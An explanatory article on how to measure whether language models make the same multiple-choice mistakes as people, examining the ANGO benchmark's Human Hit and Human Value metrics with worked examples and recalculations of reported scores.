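# Measuring whether language models share common human misconceptions

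## What accuracy leaves out about mistakes

Researchers often test language models with multiple-choice exams and report accuracy, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Accuracy shows how many mistakes a model makes, but not whether they are mistakes people usually make, such as repeating a popular myth, or mistakes hardly anyone would make.

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure whether models share human misconceptions, all of which compare a model's answers with those of real people. *ANGO* (Wang, 2024), a benchmark of Chinese civil service exam questions, introduced a score called Human Hit, in which a model earns credit for some popular wrong answers as well as for right ones.

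The problem is older than language models. Education researchers once only sorted students' answers into correct and incorrect, which hid the patterns in their errors, as Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1994) point out in *Misconceptions Reconceived*. In the late 1970s, researchers began to listen closely to what students said while working on problems. They found that many wrong answers came from ideas the students already held and did not easily give up.

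### Items, distractors and misconceptions

An item is a test question with its answer options and official correct answer. The wrong options are called distractors. In *Item analysis*, Rezigalla, Eleragi and colleagues (2024) write that items in medical exams usually have one correct answer and three or four distractors, each of which should look plausible.

Human accuracy is the share of test-takers who answered an item correctly. Test designers call this number the difficulty index, even though a high value means an easy item. The response distribution is more detailed, giving the share of people who chose each option. Suppose that 35% of people choose A, the correct answer, while 52% choose B, 10% choose C and 3% choose D. Human accuracy is then 35%, and B is both the most popular answer and the most popular wrong answer. A model also has a response distribution if researchers run it many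 times on the same item, because its answer can vary from run to run.

A misconception is a false belief or faulty rule that many people share and that repeatedly produces the same wrong answer. Smith and colleagues describe middle-school students who compare decimals as if they were whole numbers, ignoring the decimal point. Under this rule, 3.21 is larger than 3.4 because 321 is larger than 34. The rule also makes 3.671 larger than 3.4, which is correct, so that item does not reveal the misconception.

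A popular wrong answer is evidence of a misconception but not the same thing. If people who don't know the answer simply guess, their wrong answers should spread fairly evenly over the distractors, whereas a shared false belief should pile them onto one. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, measure this spread with entropy, a quantity from information theory:

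H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the class choosing distractor i. In one of their examples, twenty students answer a question with four distractors, and four get it right. If the other sixteen all choose the same distractor, H is about 0.26. If they split evenly among the four, H is about 1.86, the maximum at that accuracy. The researchers then applied the method to a standard mechanics test for which earlier studies had documented student misconceptions through interviews. On the low-scoring items with the most concentrated errors, most students who answered wrongly chose the option that matched the documented misconception.

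Any comparison also needs a chance baseline, the score to expect from a model whose answers or errors are random. On a four-option item, random guessing gives the right answer 25% of the time, and a model that errs at random picks the most popular wrong answer in one third of its errors. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of students' answers, has a higher baseline of 41.3% for predicting the exact option a student will choose, because many of its questions have only two options.

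### Two models that both score 70%

In a hypothetical test of ten items with four options each, models X and Y both answer seven correctly and miss items 4, 7 and 9. The table shows how human responses were distributed for those three items and which option each model chose.

| Item | Correct option | People choosing A | B | C | D | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 35% | 52% | 10% | 3% | B | D |
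| 7 | C | 46% | 9% | 41% | 4% | A | D |
| 9 | B | 25% | 38% | 3% | 34% | D | C |

Models X and Y both have an accuracy of 70% and missed the same items. When Model X was wrong, it always chose the most popular wrong answer, while Model Y chose options that only 3% or 4% of people chose. Only comparing their choices with the human response distribution reveals this difference. On item 9, the most popular answer is correct, although fewer than half of the people chose it, and the most popular wrong answer is D.

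Real exams contain many options like the ones Model Y chose. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* covers 737 items from exams held between 2005 and 2007. About two-thirds of the distractors each attracted fewer than 5% of candidates, and on a quarter of the items all four distractors fell below that threshold. Easy items had more of these rarely chosen distractors, so when nearly everyone gets an item right, only a handful of people may have chosen its most popular wrong answer.

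Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found evidence, in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, that a model's choice of distractor is more than noise. They analysed 189 models' answers to 31,554 items, using a statistical model in which the appeal of each option rises or falls with the language model's ability. Including the choice of distractor roughly doubled the information each item gave about ability, compared with scoring answers only as right or wrong. This does not show that models share human misconceptions, because a strong model and a weak one can prefer different distractors without either matching people.

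Accuracy can also lump wrong answers together with missing ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 15 models on 73 multiple-choice statistics questions. Grok 2-vision, one of the weaker models, answered 31.5% incorrectly and seldom declined to answer. Gemini 2.0, another weaker model, gave no response to 20.5%. A missing answer cannot match a wrong answer that is popular among people, so anyone comparing models with people has to decide how to count it.

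### Same items, same options, same reasoning

Saying that a model makes human mistakes can mean that it misses the same items as people, picks the same wrong options, or reaches them the same way. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs more data.

To show that a model misses the same items as people, researchers need item-by-item results for both. They also have to allow for chance agreement. If two answerers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 49% of items and both be wrong on 9%, so they will agree on 58%. Error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used to compare people with image-recognition systems, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A model's results can differ sharply from people's on a single item. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), OpenAI's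 GPT-5.2 gave the wrong answer to one version of a physics question in 97% of runs, while 87% of students answered the item correctly.

To show that a model picks the same wrong options as people, researchers need to know which wrong options people chose. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two image classifiers with almost the same accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats and the other bears for books. It also compares the problem to a quiz, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding, but the questions might also be ambiguous or easy to misread.

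A model can look human when researchers score its answers only as right or wrong, and much less so when they look at the answers themselves. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to repeat lists of digits. With ordinary instructions the models' recall was nearly perfect, so the researchers also reminded the models that human memory is limited and told them to imitate it. When the models then got a list wrong, their answer still had the right number of digits 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people. The models often reproduced the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle, which people seldom did.

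Showing that a model reasons as people do is harder still, because different processes can lead to the same answer. A student who says that 3.21 is larger than 3.4 may be treating decimals as whole numbers or may have guessed. To tell such explanations apart, researchers need items that vary in a controlled way, so that each explanation predicts different answers, and human data on the same items. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) used items of this kind and found that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem was enough to raise or lower the accuracy of both people and models.

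Even then, a shared effect can be misleading. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. One task is to say whether each letter in a series matches the letter two steps earlier. Both people and models reported more false matches on "lures", letters chosen to make a false match tempting. But the models also reported a match on 32.8% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7.1% for people. Hou and colleagues conclude that the shared effect does not establish a shared mechanism.

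### Who wants human mistakes, and who doesn't

Some developers want a model that makes human errors. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, list uses for one such as training teachers, testing AI tutors and simulating people in social science. In one of their examples, a student who thinks "range" means the largest number, rather than the largest minus the smallest, gives the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 as 17 instead of 27. A trainee teacher can't practise correcting this mistake on a simulated student who never makes it. Wang and colleagues, who ran the digit experiment, similarly argue that if developers train a teaching assistant on simulated users who remember everything, it will probably expect too much of real ones. In *ANGO*, Wang aims more broadly for AI agents that seem human rather than all-knowing.

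Most assistants should not repeat human errors. A person asking for medical or legal information does not benefit when an assistant shares the public's false beliefs. The benchmark TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat such beliefs.

Tutors and test designers, by contrast, need to predict mistakes without making them. *FoundationalASSIST* cites research in which students improved more on an item when their teacher could identify the distractor that students would choose most often. Test designers need this skill too, because a distractor that nobody chooses adds little to a question. The skill is distinct from knowing the subject, so a model's own answers are a poor guide to it. A model that gets every item right may be unable to say which wrong option most students would choose, and the only way to find out is to ask it to predict.

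Whether this result is desirable therefore depends on how the model will be used. A model that usually errs by choosing the most popular wrong answer might suit someone building a simulated classroom, but the same tendency would be a defect in a medical adviser.

### When few errors remain

Comparing errors becomes harder as models improve, because there are fewer errors to compare. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) tested models of different sizes on 3,202 items for which they had student response distributions. When choosing among lettered options, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), made 1,781 errors, while the largest, with 72 billion, made 435.

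The fewer errors a model makes, the less precisely we can estimate how often it chooses the most popular wrong answer. Suppose half of a model's errors match that answer. With 1,781 errors, the usual 95% margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points. With 435 errors, it is 4.7 points. A model that answered 99% of the items correctly would make only 32 errors, and the margin would be about 17 points, just wide enough to include the chance baseline of one in three. In the ten-item example, a model picking distractors at random would match Model X's record one time in 27, so luck could explain that record.

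Error consistency has the same problem. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that the measure is undefined if both answerers are perfect and always zero if only one is. On its scale from −1 to 1, they found 95% confidence intervals about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials. That is roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in an influential earlier study of image recognition. They recommend choosing test material that people get right about half the time.

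A strong model's errors are also unlikely to be a random sample of a weak model's errors. They may fall on harder items, or include a larger proportion of items with ambiguous wording or a mistaken official answer. If a strong model chooses the most popular wrong answer more often than a weak one, its errors may be more like those of humans, or the items it still misses may happen to have one very tempting distractor. Comparing the two models only on items that both miss removes some of the difference in items, but leaves even fewer errors to compare.

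Harder tests make it easier to compare mistakes, up to a point. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, a study of image recognition, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) note that people and models can appear to agree on clear images merely because both make few errors. Distorted images produce more errors to compare, but when the distortion was so severe that people could only guess, they agreed much less with one another about which images they got wrong. The researchers therefore use agreement between people as the upper limit for agreement between a model and people. Running a model many times on each item gives a better estimate of its response distribution on that item, but provides no evidence about other items.

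## How ANGO defines Human Hit and Human Value

ANGO's questions are hard for both people and models, so there are many mistakes to compare. Average human accuracy on its test set is about 61%. Wang tested 19 language models on it, and the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-4, missed 748 of the 1,768 items. The benchmark's paper appeared in January 2024, so its results are now dated, but its two metrics are still a simple way to give a model credit for typical human errors.

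### The exam and its human data

All the questions come from the Administrative Proficiency Test, an entirely multiple-choice part of the Chinese civil service exam. Wang collected 674,675 records from official and mock exams held between 2008 and 2023. Many were duplicates because mock exams often reuse old questions. After Wang removed the duplicates and every question that contained a picture, 71,149 questions remained. The source stored mathematical formulas as images, so Wang converted 5,574 different formulas to text with character-recognition software and checked them by hand.

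Each item has one to six labels, called keypoints, which name the skills or topics it requires. The 171 keypoints form a tree with five main branches: comprehension and expression, quantitative relations, material analysis (answering from a long passage or a set of figures), judgement and inference, and general knowledge.

The only human data that Human Hit and Human Value use are an item's human accuracy and its most popular wrong answer, which Wang calls "Most Wrong". A distractor that 60% of people chose and one that 20% chose are both "Most Wrong" if no other distractor on the same item was more popular.

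Human accuracy also enters ANGO's difficulty score:

S(q) = α·M(q) − β·Acc(q) − γ·Σ Acc(K)

Here M(q) is the number of marks that question q carries in the real exam, and Acc(q) is its human accuracy. Acc(K) is the average human accuracy on all questions with keypoint K, and the sum runs over the keypoints of question q. The constants α, β and γ weight the parts. A question scores as harder if it carries more marks, or if people do badly on it or on others that share its keypoints. Wang sorted the questions into nine difficulty levels by this score. The levels do not affect Human Hit or Human Value, which use the plain human accuracy of each item.

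To build the test set, Wang first drew one random item for each of the 988 combinations of keypoints in the data. An algorithm then repeatedly added a random item from the combination whose keypoints were scarcest in the test set so far, until every keypoint had a fixed number of items or had no more items to add. The resulting 1,768 items give rare keypoints more weight than a real exam would, so the human average of 61% may not match candidates' actual exam scores.

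### How the models took the test

Each prompt used few-shot prompting, giving several solved questions and then the item with a blank for the answer. One solved question in Wang's sample prompt gives population figures for 2021 and asks for China's sex ratio, with the options 105.1, 111.3, 135.7 and 150.7, followed by the correct letter, A. Where possible, the solved questions had exactly the same combination of keypoints as the item. If none existed, the program searched for questions that shared a single keypoint, and then for questions from nearby parts of the tree. When a prompt grew too long, the program dropped the least similar examples, which came last.

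The solved questions came with their official answers. Unlike the prompts in the digit-recall experiment, the ANGO prompt did not include information about what people usually choose or instructions to imitate them. If a model chose the most popular wrong answer, it did so after being shown examples of correct answers.

Wang shuffled the options of every item before giving it to the models, so that they could not benefit from patterns in the order. Without shuffling, a model that tends to answer B could score well on an exam where B is often correct. Because shuffling changes the letter of the most popular wrong answer, the scoring has to identify that answer by its content.

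Some items in the dataset have several correct options, so Wang could not use the common method of taking whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, which yields only one letter. Wang had the models write their answers instead. For base models, which have only learned to continue text, Wang counted the first line of output as the answer. Chat models, which have had further training to hold conversations, often did not follow the expected format, so Wang used search patterns to extract the options they named. The definitions of the two metrics still refer to a single predicted option and give no separate rule for items with several correct ones.

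A model could not score on a question without naming an option. According to Wang, ChatGPT tended to respond to difficult questions by saying that the information was insufficient or that it could not answer. Such a response lowers both accuracy and Human Hit, even if many people would also have been unsure.

Wang also mostly avoided having the models reason in writing before they answered, a technique called chain of thought, because earlier work on another Chinese benchmark had found that it made models perform worse. Wang could not control this for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which were available only through a company's online interface, so they may have reasoned at greater length than the other 17 models.

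### Why a failure might be valuable

Accuracy remained ANGO's main measure. Under the heading "Valuable Failure", Wang argues for adding others because correct answers alone do not capture how people behave and think. A benchmark that ignores common human errors may therefore hold back work on what Wang calls "truly human-centric AI".

Most people know little about most subjects, and Wang argues that these limits help make them human by shaping their values, ways of thinking and eventually personalities. On this view, a system that knew everything would lack what produced those traits, so developers who want an AI system to seem human should give it some credit for failing where people fail. Wang mentions generative agents, which are simulated characters controlled by a language model, as a possible use.

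Wang gives the link between limited knowledge and human character as a reason for the metrics, but did not test it in an experiment. A simulated shopkeeper who gets a top score on the civil service exam would be unconvincing, but it is less clear that picking the same wrong option as most candidates would give the shopkeeper a personality. Wang's claim for Human Hit itself is more modest: it is an approximate way to tell whether a model has a tendency similar to the widespread misconceptions in the data.

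### Correct Hits, Wrong Hits and their weights

The first step in calculating Human Hit is to look up an item's human accuracy, which decides which answer will earn credit.

If human accuracy is above 50%, only the right answer counts, and a model that gives it scores a Correct Hit. If human accuracy is below 50%, only the most popular wrong answer counts, and a model that chooses it scores a Wrong Hit. Human Hit is the sum of the two. Wang reports it both as a count and as a percentage of all items:

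Human Hit (%) = 100 × (Correct Hits + Wrong Hits) / N

N is the number of items in the test. On an ordinary item, exactly one option counts as a hit, so a model that guesses at random among four options should have a Human Hit of about 25%, the same as its expected accuracy.

Human Hit treats every hit alike. It makes no difference whether 51% or 99% of people got an item right. Human Value corrects this by weighting each hit:

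Human Value = (1/N) × Σ w(q), summed over all hits

w(q) = Acc(q) if Acc(q) ≥ 0.5

w(q) = 1 − Acc(q) if Acc(q) < 0.5

A Correct Hit counts for the share of people who answered correctly, and a Wrong Hit counts for the share who answered incorrectly, including those who chose a different distractor from the model. If 30% of people get an item right, 45% choose distractor A, and 25% split between two other distractors, a model that chooses A gets 0.70 rather than 0.45.

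Human Value is the sum of the weights of the hits divided by the total number of items, so every miss lowers it. Each weight lies between 0.5 and 1, so a model's Human Value is at least half its Human Hit percentage and at most equal to it.

Wang's verbal definition of hits covers only items with human accuracy above or below 50%, so it omits an item that exactly half of people got right. The formula gives such an item a weight of 0.5, on the same branch as Correct Hits. A larger problem with the threshold is that the correct answer can be the most popular one even when human accuracy is below 50%, as on item 9 of the earlier ten-item example.

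### Four items scored by hand

The four items in this table are invented. Each shows a different combination of human and model results.

| Item | Correct option | People choosing A | B | C | D | Model's answer | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 6% | 80% | 9% | 5% | B | Correct Hit | 0.80 |
| 2 | C | 45% | 15% | 30% | 10% | A | Wrong Hit | 0.70 |
| 3 | A | 40% | 5% | 45% | 10% | A | No hit | 0 |
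| 4 | D | 4% | 24% | 7% | 65% | B | No hit | 0 |

On item 1, most people and the model were right. On item 2, only 30% of people were right, and the model chose the most popular wrong answer. The model answered item 3 correctly but scored zero, because 40% of people were right and only answer C could score. On item 4, it chose the most popular wrong answer and again scored zero, because 65% of people were right.

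The model answered items 1 and 3 correctly, so its accuracy is 50%. Its hits were on items 1 and 2, so its Human Hit is also 50%. Its Human Value is (0.80 + 0.70) / 4, or 37.5%.

A model would have to answer B, A, C and D to reach a Human Hit of 100%. Its Human Value would then be (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.65) / 4, or 68.75%, the highest possible on these four items. The maximum depends on how far people agreed about what was right, and would be 100% only if, on each item, everyone had answered correctly or everyone had answered incorrectly.

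### The scores of 19 models

Wang had a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and so chose fairly small models plus two available online, GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The number in names such as Baichuan2-13B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Baichuan2-13B and Qwen-7B come from Chinese companies and were trained extensively in Chinese. LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, was trained mostly in English.

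| | Correct answers | Accuracy | Hits | Human Hit | Human Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human" row | 1,208 | 60.6% | 1,768 | 100% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4 | 1,020 | 57.7% | 961 | 54.4% | 40.3% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 840 | 47.5% | 870 | 49.2% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 820 | 46.4% | 811 | 45.9% | 33.6% |
| ChatGPT | 771 | 43.6% | 797 | 45.1% | 33.0% |
| LLaMA-7B | 436 | 24.7% | 514 | 29.1% | 20.7% |

The "Human" row combines many people's answers rather than reporting one person's test. Its accuracy of 60.6% is the average human accuracy across the 1,768 items. Its 1,208 "correct answers" are the items on which human accuracy was above 50%, so they make up a different share of the test set, 68.3%. The row's Human Hit is 100% by definition, because the row represents an answerer who always gives whichever answer earns a hit. Its Human Value of 70.8% is therefore the maximum for this test set, like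 the 68.75% in the invented example.

LLaMA-7B, at the bottom of the table, is about as accurate as random guessing on four-option items. Its Human Hit is four percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing. Guessing would give a Human Value of 17.7%, a quarter of the maximum, and LLaMA-7B scores three points above that.

Subtracting a model's correct answers from its hits gives −59 for GPT-4 and +78 for LLaMA-7B. A correct answer to an item that most people got right adds one to both counts, so it cancels out. The difference is therefore the number of Wrong Hits minus the number of correct answers on items that most people missed. On those items, GPT-4 answered correctly more often than it chose the most popular wrong answer, while LLaMA-7B did the opposite. Of the 19 models, only GPT-4 and Qwen-7B had a Human Hit below their accuracy. Wang's table gives total hits without dividing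 them into Correct Hits and Wrong Hits, so we don't know how many popular mistakes each model made.

GPT-4 and people were also strong in different subjects. GPT-4 was more accurate than people on general knowledge (58.9% versus 46.3%) but less accurate on material analysis (45.4% versus 69.1%). Both gaps probably reduced its number of hits, because a model gets no credit for answering correctly where people often fail, or for making errors where people usually succeed.

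The same pattern appears across difficulty levels. On the hardest items in the test set, at level 7, people averaged 27.6% and GPT-4 34.3%. On the much easier items at level 3, people averaged 88.9% and GPT-4 80.8%. Wang attributes the models' success on hard questions to their memory of many facts about specialised subjects. People, in this account, know less but are better at finding a solution from limited information.

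Weighting the hits changes the order of the models only slightly. Baichuan-13B had 777 hits and InternLM-7B had 774, but InternLM-7B had the higher Human Value (32.2% against 32.0%) because its hits were on items where a larger share of people fell on the same side. Dividing Human Value by Human Hit gives the average weight of a hit, which was 0.74 for GPT-4 and 0.71 for LLaMA-7B.

### What Wang concluded from the scores

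Models with higher accuracy generally had a higher Human Value. Wang takes this correlation as a sign that Human Value reflects real ability.

The correlation is not perfect, so Wang concludes that Human Value is a distinct indicator from accuracy. For example, the original LLaMA-13B gave 42 more correct answers than LLaMA-7B, but its Human Value was slightly lower, at 20.5% against 20.7%. Two other models, LLaMA2-13B and ChineseLLaMA2-7B, each answered 534 items correctly, but their Human Values were 23.5% and 23.3%. Differences of 0.2 percentage points are too small to rank two models on 1,768 items, but they show that accuracy does not determine Human Value.

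Wang also concludes that models with a higher Human Value tend to give human-like responses in conversation rather than strictly correct ones, so the metric could guide the training of systems meant to be "human-like" rather than "omniscient". However, Wang tested the models on multiple-choice questions, not in conversation, and did not ask people to judge how human they seemed. GPT-4, the most accurate of the 19 models, also had the highest Human Value, so by Wang's reasoning it was also the most human-like.

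### A leaderboard with one season

Wang announced on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, that the ANGO leaderboard would start a new season every two months. Each season would begin with a new test set, and some questions would be removed at its end. This was meant to stop models from doing well merely because their training data included the test questions. Wang also planned to remove questions that every model answered correctly, since these no longer helped to tell models apart.

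Only the first season seems to have taken place. Its dataset, Hugging Face's *ANGO-S1* (2023), has been public since at least 27 September 2023, according to its change history, about four months before the paper. In August 2025 Hugging Face's *ANGO-Leaderboard* was marked "Sleeping", meaning the app had shut down for lack of use, and its code had not changed for almost two years. There is no sign of newer scores or of other researchers adopting Human Hit or Human Value, so the figures describe models of 2023. Because the items are public, anyone testing a current model on them would first have to consider whether it had seen them in training.

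The old scores are also hard to recalculate. An early version of the leaderboard used the names "Wrong Hit" and "Wrong Value", and a user complained on Hugging Face that they could not work out the "wrong value" from the figures in the table. Human Value cannot be calculated from the published results table either, because the table lists how many hits each model had but not the human accuracy on each item where the model scored a hit.

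## What a Human Hit score can and cannot show

Wang published each model's totals but not its answers to individual items. The totals are enough to calculate how a flawless model, a random guesser or a typical exam candidate would score on ANGO. These calculated scores are not in Wang's paper, and they assume that every item has four options and one correct answer, although some items have several correct answers.

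Human accuracy was above 50% on 1,208 of the 1,768 items. Call these the easy items and the other 560 the hard items. The "Human" row of Wang's results gives an average human accuracy of 60.56% and a Human Value of 70.80%. Both figures count the people who were right on easy items. On hard items, the first counts the people who were right and the second counts those who were wrong. If e is average human accuracy on the easy items and h is average human accuracy on the hard ones, then:

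(1208e + 560h) / 1768 = 0.6056

(1208e + 560(1 − h)) / 1768 = 0.7080

The solution is e = 72.9% and h = 33.8%. Two of Wang's other tables give average human accuracy as 62.5%, but weighting the average for each difficulty level by its number of items gives 60.6%.

### A popular right answer that scores nothing

Suppose that 40% of people choose the correct answer, A, while 35% choose B, 15% choose C and 10% choose D. Human accuracy is below 50%, so a model earns a hit only if it answers B, and that hit has a weight of 0.60 in Human Value. A model that answers A scores nothing, even though more people chose A than any other option.

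The rule makes some sense as two guesses about a person. The first is whether the person will be right, and "wrong" is the better bet, with a 60% chance. The second is which wrong answer the person will give, and B is the most likely. But someone betting on a random test-taker's answer should skip the first guess and pick A, the correct answer, which wins 40% of the time, compared with 35% for B.

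The rule also switches abruptly at 50%. If 51% of people choose the correct answer and the three wrong answers get 25%, 14% and 10%, a model scores by giving the correct answer. If 2% of people then switch from the correct answer to the most popular wrong one, the model has to give that wrong answer to score, although only 27% of people chose it and the weight is still 0.51.

With four options, the correct answer can be the most popular one and still get no credit only if human accuracy is between 25% and 50%. Below 25%, at least one distractor must be more popular. Human accuracy averaged 33.8% on the 560 hard items, so at least 198 of them must fall in this range. Wang's totals do not show how many of those items had the correct answer as the most popular choice.

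A simpler rule is to compare the model with the most popular answer, right or wrong. For a silhouette recognition task, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, takes the most common response of ten people as the target and reports accuracy separately. The two scores differed, so a model could name objects well without giving the answer people usually gave. On the 40% item, this rule would credit A. However, the rule does not make a score less dependent on accuracy. On ANGO, it would credit the correct answer on all 1,208 easy items and some of the hard ones.

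NEWTON, a benchmark about the physical properties of everyday objects, also uses the most popular answer. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Physical Reasoning?*, had at least four people rate each object on a three-point scale, for example for how easily it breaks. They kept a rating only if at least three-quarters of the raters agreed and the answer was at one end of the scale, so the 40% problem cannot arise. On questions like those the raters answered, they scored models by agreement:

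Agreement = (share of the model's answers that match the human majority) × (share of people's answers that match it)

GPT-4 scored 49.7%. The "Human" figure of 84.4% is the second factor in the formula alone, so it is the highest score a model could get. A typical rater would score only about 71% by the same formula (0.844 × 0.844).

NEWTON's scores cannot reveal a shared misconception because NEWTON treats the human majority's answer as correct. If most raters wrongly thought that an object was brittle, a model would gain credit for making the same mistake and lose it for answering correctly. ANGO's official answers do not depend on what candidates chose, so a popular answer can be wrong.

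### A perfect model looks human

A model that answered every ANGO item correctly would share no misconceptions with anyone. It would still score a Correct Hit on all 1,208 easy items, for a Human Hit of 68.3%. That score and its Human Value of 49.8% would both be higher than those of any model Wang tested.

| | Accuracy | Human Hit | Human Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 17.7% |
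| GPT-4 | 57.7% | 54.4% | 40.3% |
| Random test-taker (expected) | 60.6% | 57–71% | 41–56% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 68.3% | 49.8% |
| "Human" row | 60.6% | 100% | 70.8% |

To see how far accuracy drives the score, take a model that is equally accurate on easy and hard items. Let a be its accuracy and m the share of its errors on hard items that fall on the most popular wrong answer. Then:

Human Hit = (1208a + 560(1 − a)m) / 1768

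Each additional percentage point of accuracy adds about 12 Correct Hits and removes at most 5.6 Wrong Hits, so a more accurate model always has a higher Human Hit if m stays the same.

A model can share far more popular mistakes than a more accurate model and still get a lower Human Hit score. For example, a model with 75% accuracy whose errors are spread evenly over the distractors scores 53.9%, while a model with 50% accuracy that chooses the most popular wrong answer every time it misses a hard item scores 50.0%.

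Much of the correlation between accuracy and Human Value is built into the metric, since more than two-thirds of the items reward only the correct answer. Wang took the correlation as a sign that Human Value reflects real ability, but it would appear even if models' errors were unrelated to people's errors.

### One candidate is not the crowd

No real candidate would match the 100% in the "Human" row. A fairer comparison is with a new test-taker drawn at random for each item, since no candidate sat all 1,768.

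On the easy items, these people would answer correctly 72.9% of the time, for about 881 Correct Hits. On the hard items, they would make about 371 errors. How many of these are Wrong Hits depends on how popular each item's most popular wrong answer is, which Wang did not publish. If the errors were spread evenly over three distractors, a third (124) would be Wrong Hits. If everyone who erred on an item chose the same distractor, all 371 would be. The expected total is therefore between 1,005 and 1,252 hits, or a Human Hit of 57% to 71%.

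GPT-4's 54.4% is just below the bottom of this range, so a typical candidate might not have scored much higher, even though the "Human" row shows 100%. The perfect model's 68.3% is inside the range, so Human Hit alone cannot distinguish a typical candidate from a model that never makes a mistake.

*Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018), which introduced a set of questions for testing language models, separates individual from group performance by defining human accuracy on a question as the chance that a randomly chosen person gets it right. The researchers point out that even if they had kept only questions that all five of their test-takers answered correctly, it would be wrong to claim 100% human accuracy.

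The gap can be large when people disagree. In *TASTE* (2026), panels of five professional designers chose between two AI-generated designs at a time. A randomly selected designer agreed with the panel's majority on only 74.1% of pairs, so a model with that score would match the majority as often as a typical designer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how people and models labelled texts. Models generally agreed more with the majority vote of three people than with the individuals. A majority vote removes some of the individual variation that a model cannot predict.

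A group's combined answers can also be more accurate than those of its average member. In an experiment in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people chose suitable exercises for fictional characters and were right 30% of the time on average. A model trained on those choices was right 60% of the time. On ANGO, the most popular answer is correct on at least 68.3% of items, while the average test-taker is right on 60.6%. Someone who always chose the most popular answer would therefore probably outscore most test-takers.

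### Popular mistakes on the hard items

Subtracting a model's correct answers from its hits cancels out the easy items and leaves:

Hits − correct answers = Wrong Hits − correct answers on hard items

The score should be about zero for random guessing and is −560 for a perfect model. A model that chose the most popular wrong answer on every hard item would score +560. GPT-4 scored −59, Qwen-7B −9, Baichuan2-13B +30, and LLaMA-7B +78.

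GPT-4 has the highest Human Hit of the 19 models but the lowest score on this measure, and its accuracy helps to explain both. It gets many Correct Hits on the easy items because it answers more questions correctly. On the hard items, which most people got wrong, its accuracy makes it more likely to give the correct answer instead of the popular mistake.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the uncertainty of a difference between two scores on the same questions:

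SE = √(Var(d) / n)

Here n is the number of questions and d is the difference on each question, which is +1 for a Wrong Hit, −1 for a correct answer on a hard item and 0 otherwise. The 95% margin, 1.96 times the standard error, is at most about 46 items for any of these four models. The figures for GPT-4 and LLaMA-7B are therefore clearly different from zero, but those for Qwen-7B and Baichuan2-13B may not be.

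Hits minus correct answers still depends on accuracy, because each correct answer on a hard item lowers it. To tell whether a model's errors resemble people's, we need to know how often it chooses the most popular wrong answer when it misses a hard item. We can estimate this roughly from Wang's difficulty levels. Levels 6 and 7 together contain 542 items, close to the 560 hard items. GPT-4 answered 41.5% of them correctly and LLaMA-7B 20.1%. The table applies each model's accuracy at these levels to the hard items.

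| | Hits minus correct | Correct on hard items | Wrong Hits | Wrong Hits as share of hard items | Wrong Hits as share of errors on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (estimate) | −59 | 232 | 173 | 31% | 53% |
| Qwen-7B (estimate) | −9 | 190 | 181 | 32% | 49% |
| Baichuan2-13B (estimate) | +30 | 170 | 200 | 36% | 51% |
| LLaMA-7B (estimate) | +78 | 113 | 191 | 34% | 43% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 140 | 140 | 25% | 33% |
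| Random test-taker | −66 to +181 | 190 | 124–371 | 22–66% | 33–100% |

By this estimate, GPT-4 made fewer popular mistakes than LLaMA-7B because it made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of its mistakes were popular ones. When they answered incorrectly, all four models chose the most popular wrong answer more often than the one-in-three rate expected by chance.

The estimate is too rough to rank the models. People averaged 39.9% on levels 6 and 7, compared with 33.8% on the hard items, so the two sets differ in difficulty. If the hard items were also harder for the models, and GPT-4 answered 200 of them correctly while LLaMA-7B answered 97, the last column would show 39% for GPT-4 and 38% for LLaMA-7B, and the difference between them would almost disappear.

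The last row of the table also makes GPT-4's −59 less informative. A random test-taker could expect a score as low as −66 if people's errors were spread evenly. A negative score means that a model chose the right answer on more hard items than it chose the popular wrong answer, which could also be true of a person.

### Mistakes the score never looks at

Human Hit ignores which distractor a model chooses on an easy item. GPT-4 had 961 hits in total, so at most 961 were Correct Hits, and it must have missed at least 247 of the 1,208 easy items. At least 33% of its 748 errors therefore could not earn credit. If the estimate of 232 correct answers on hard items is right, it missed 420 easy items, which is more than half of its errors.

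Some of those errors may reflect human misconceptions. On item 4 of the earlier hand-scored example, the 24% of people who chose the same distractor may well share a false belief, but a model that also chooses it gets no more credit than one that chooses an option almost nobody picked.

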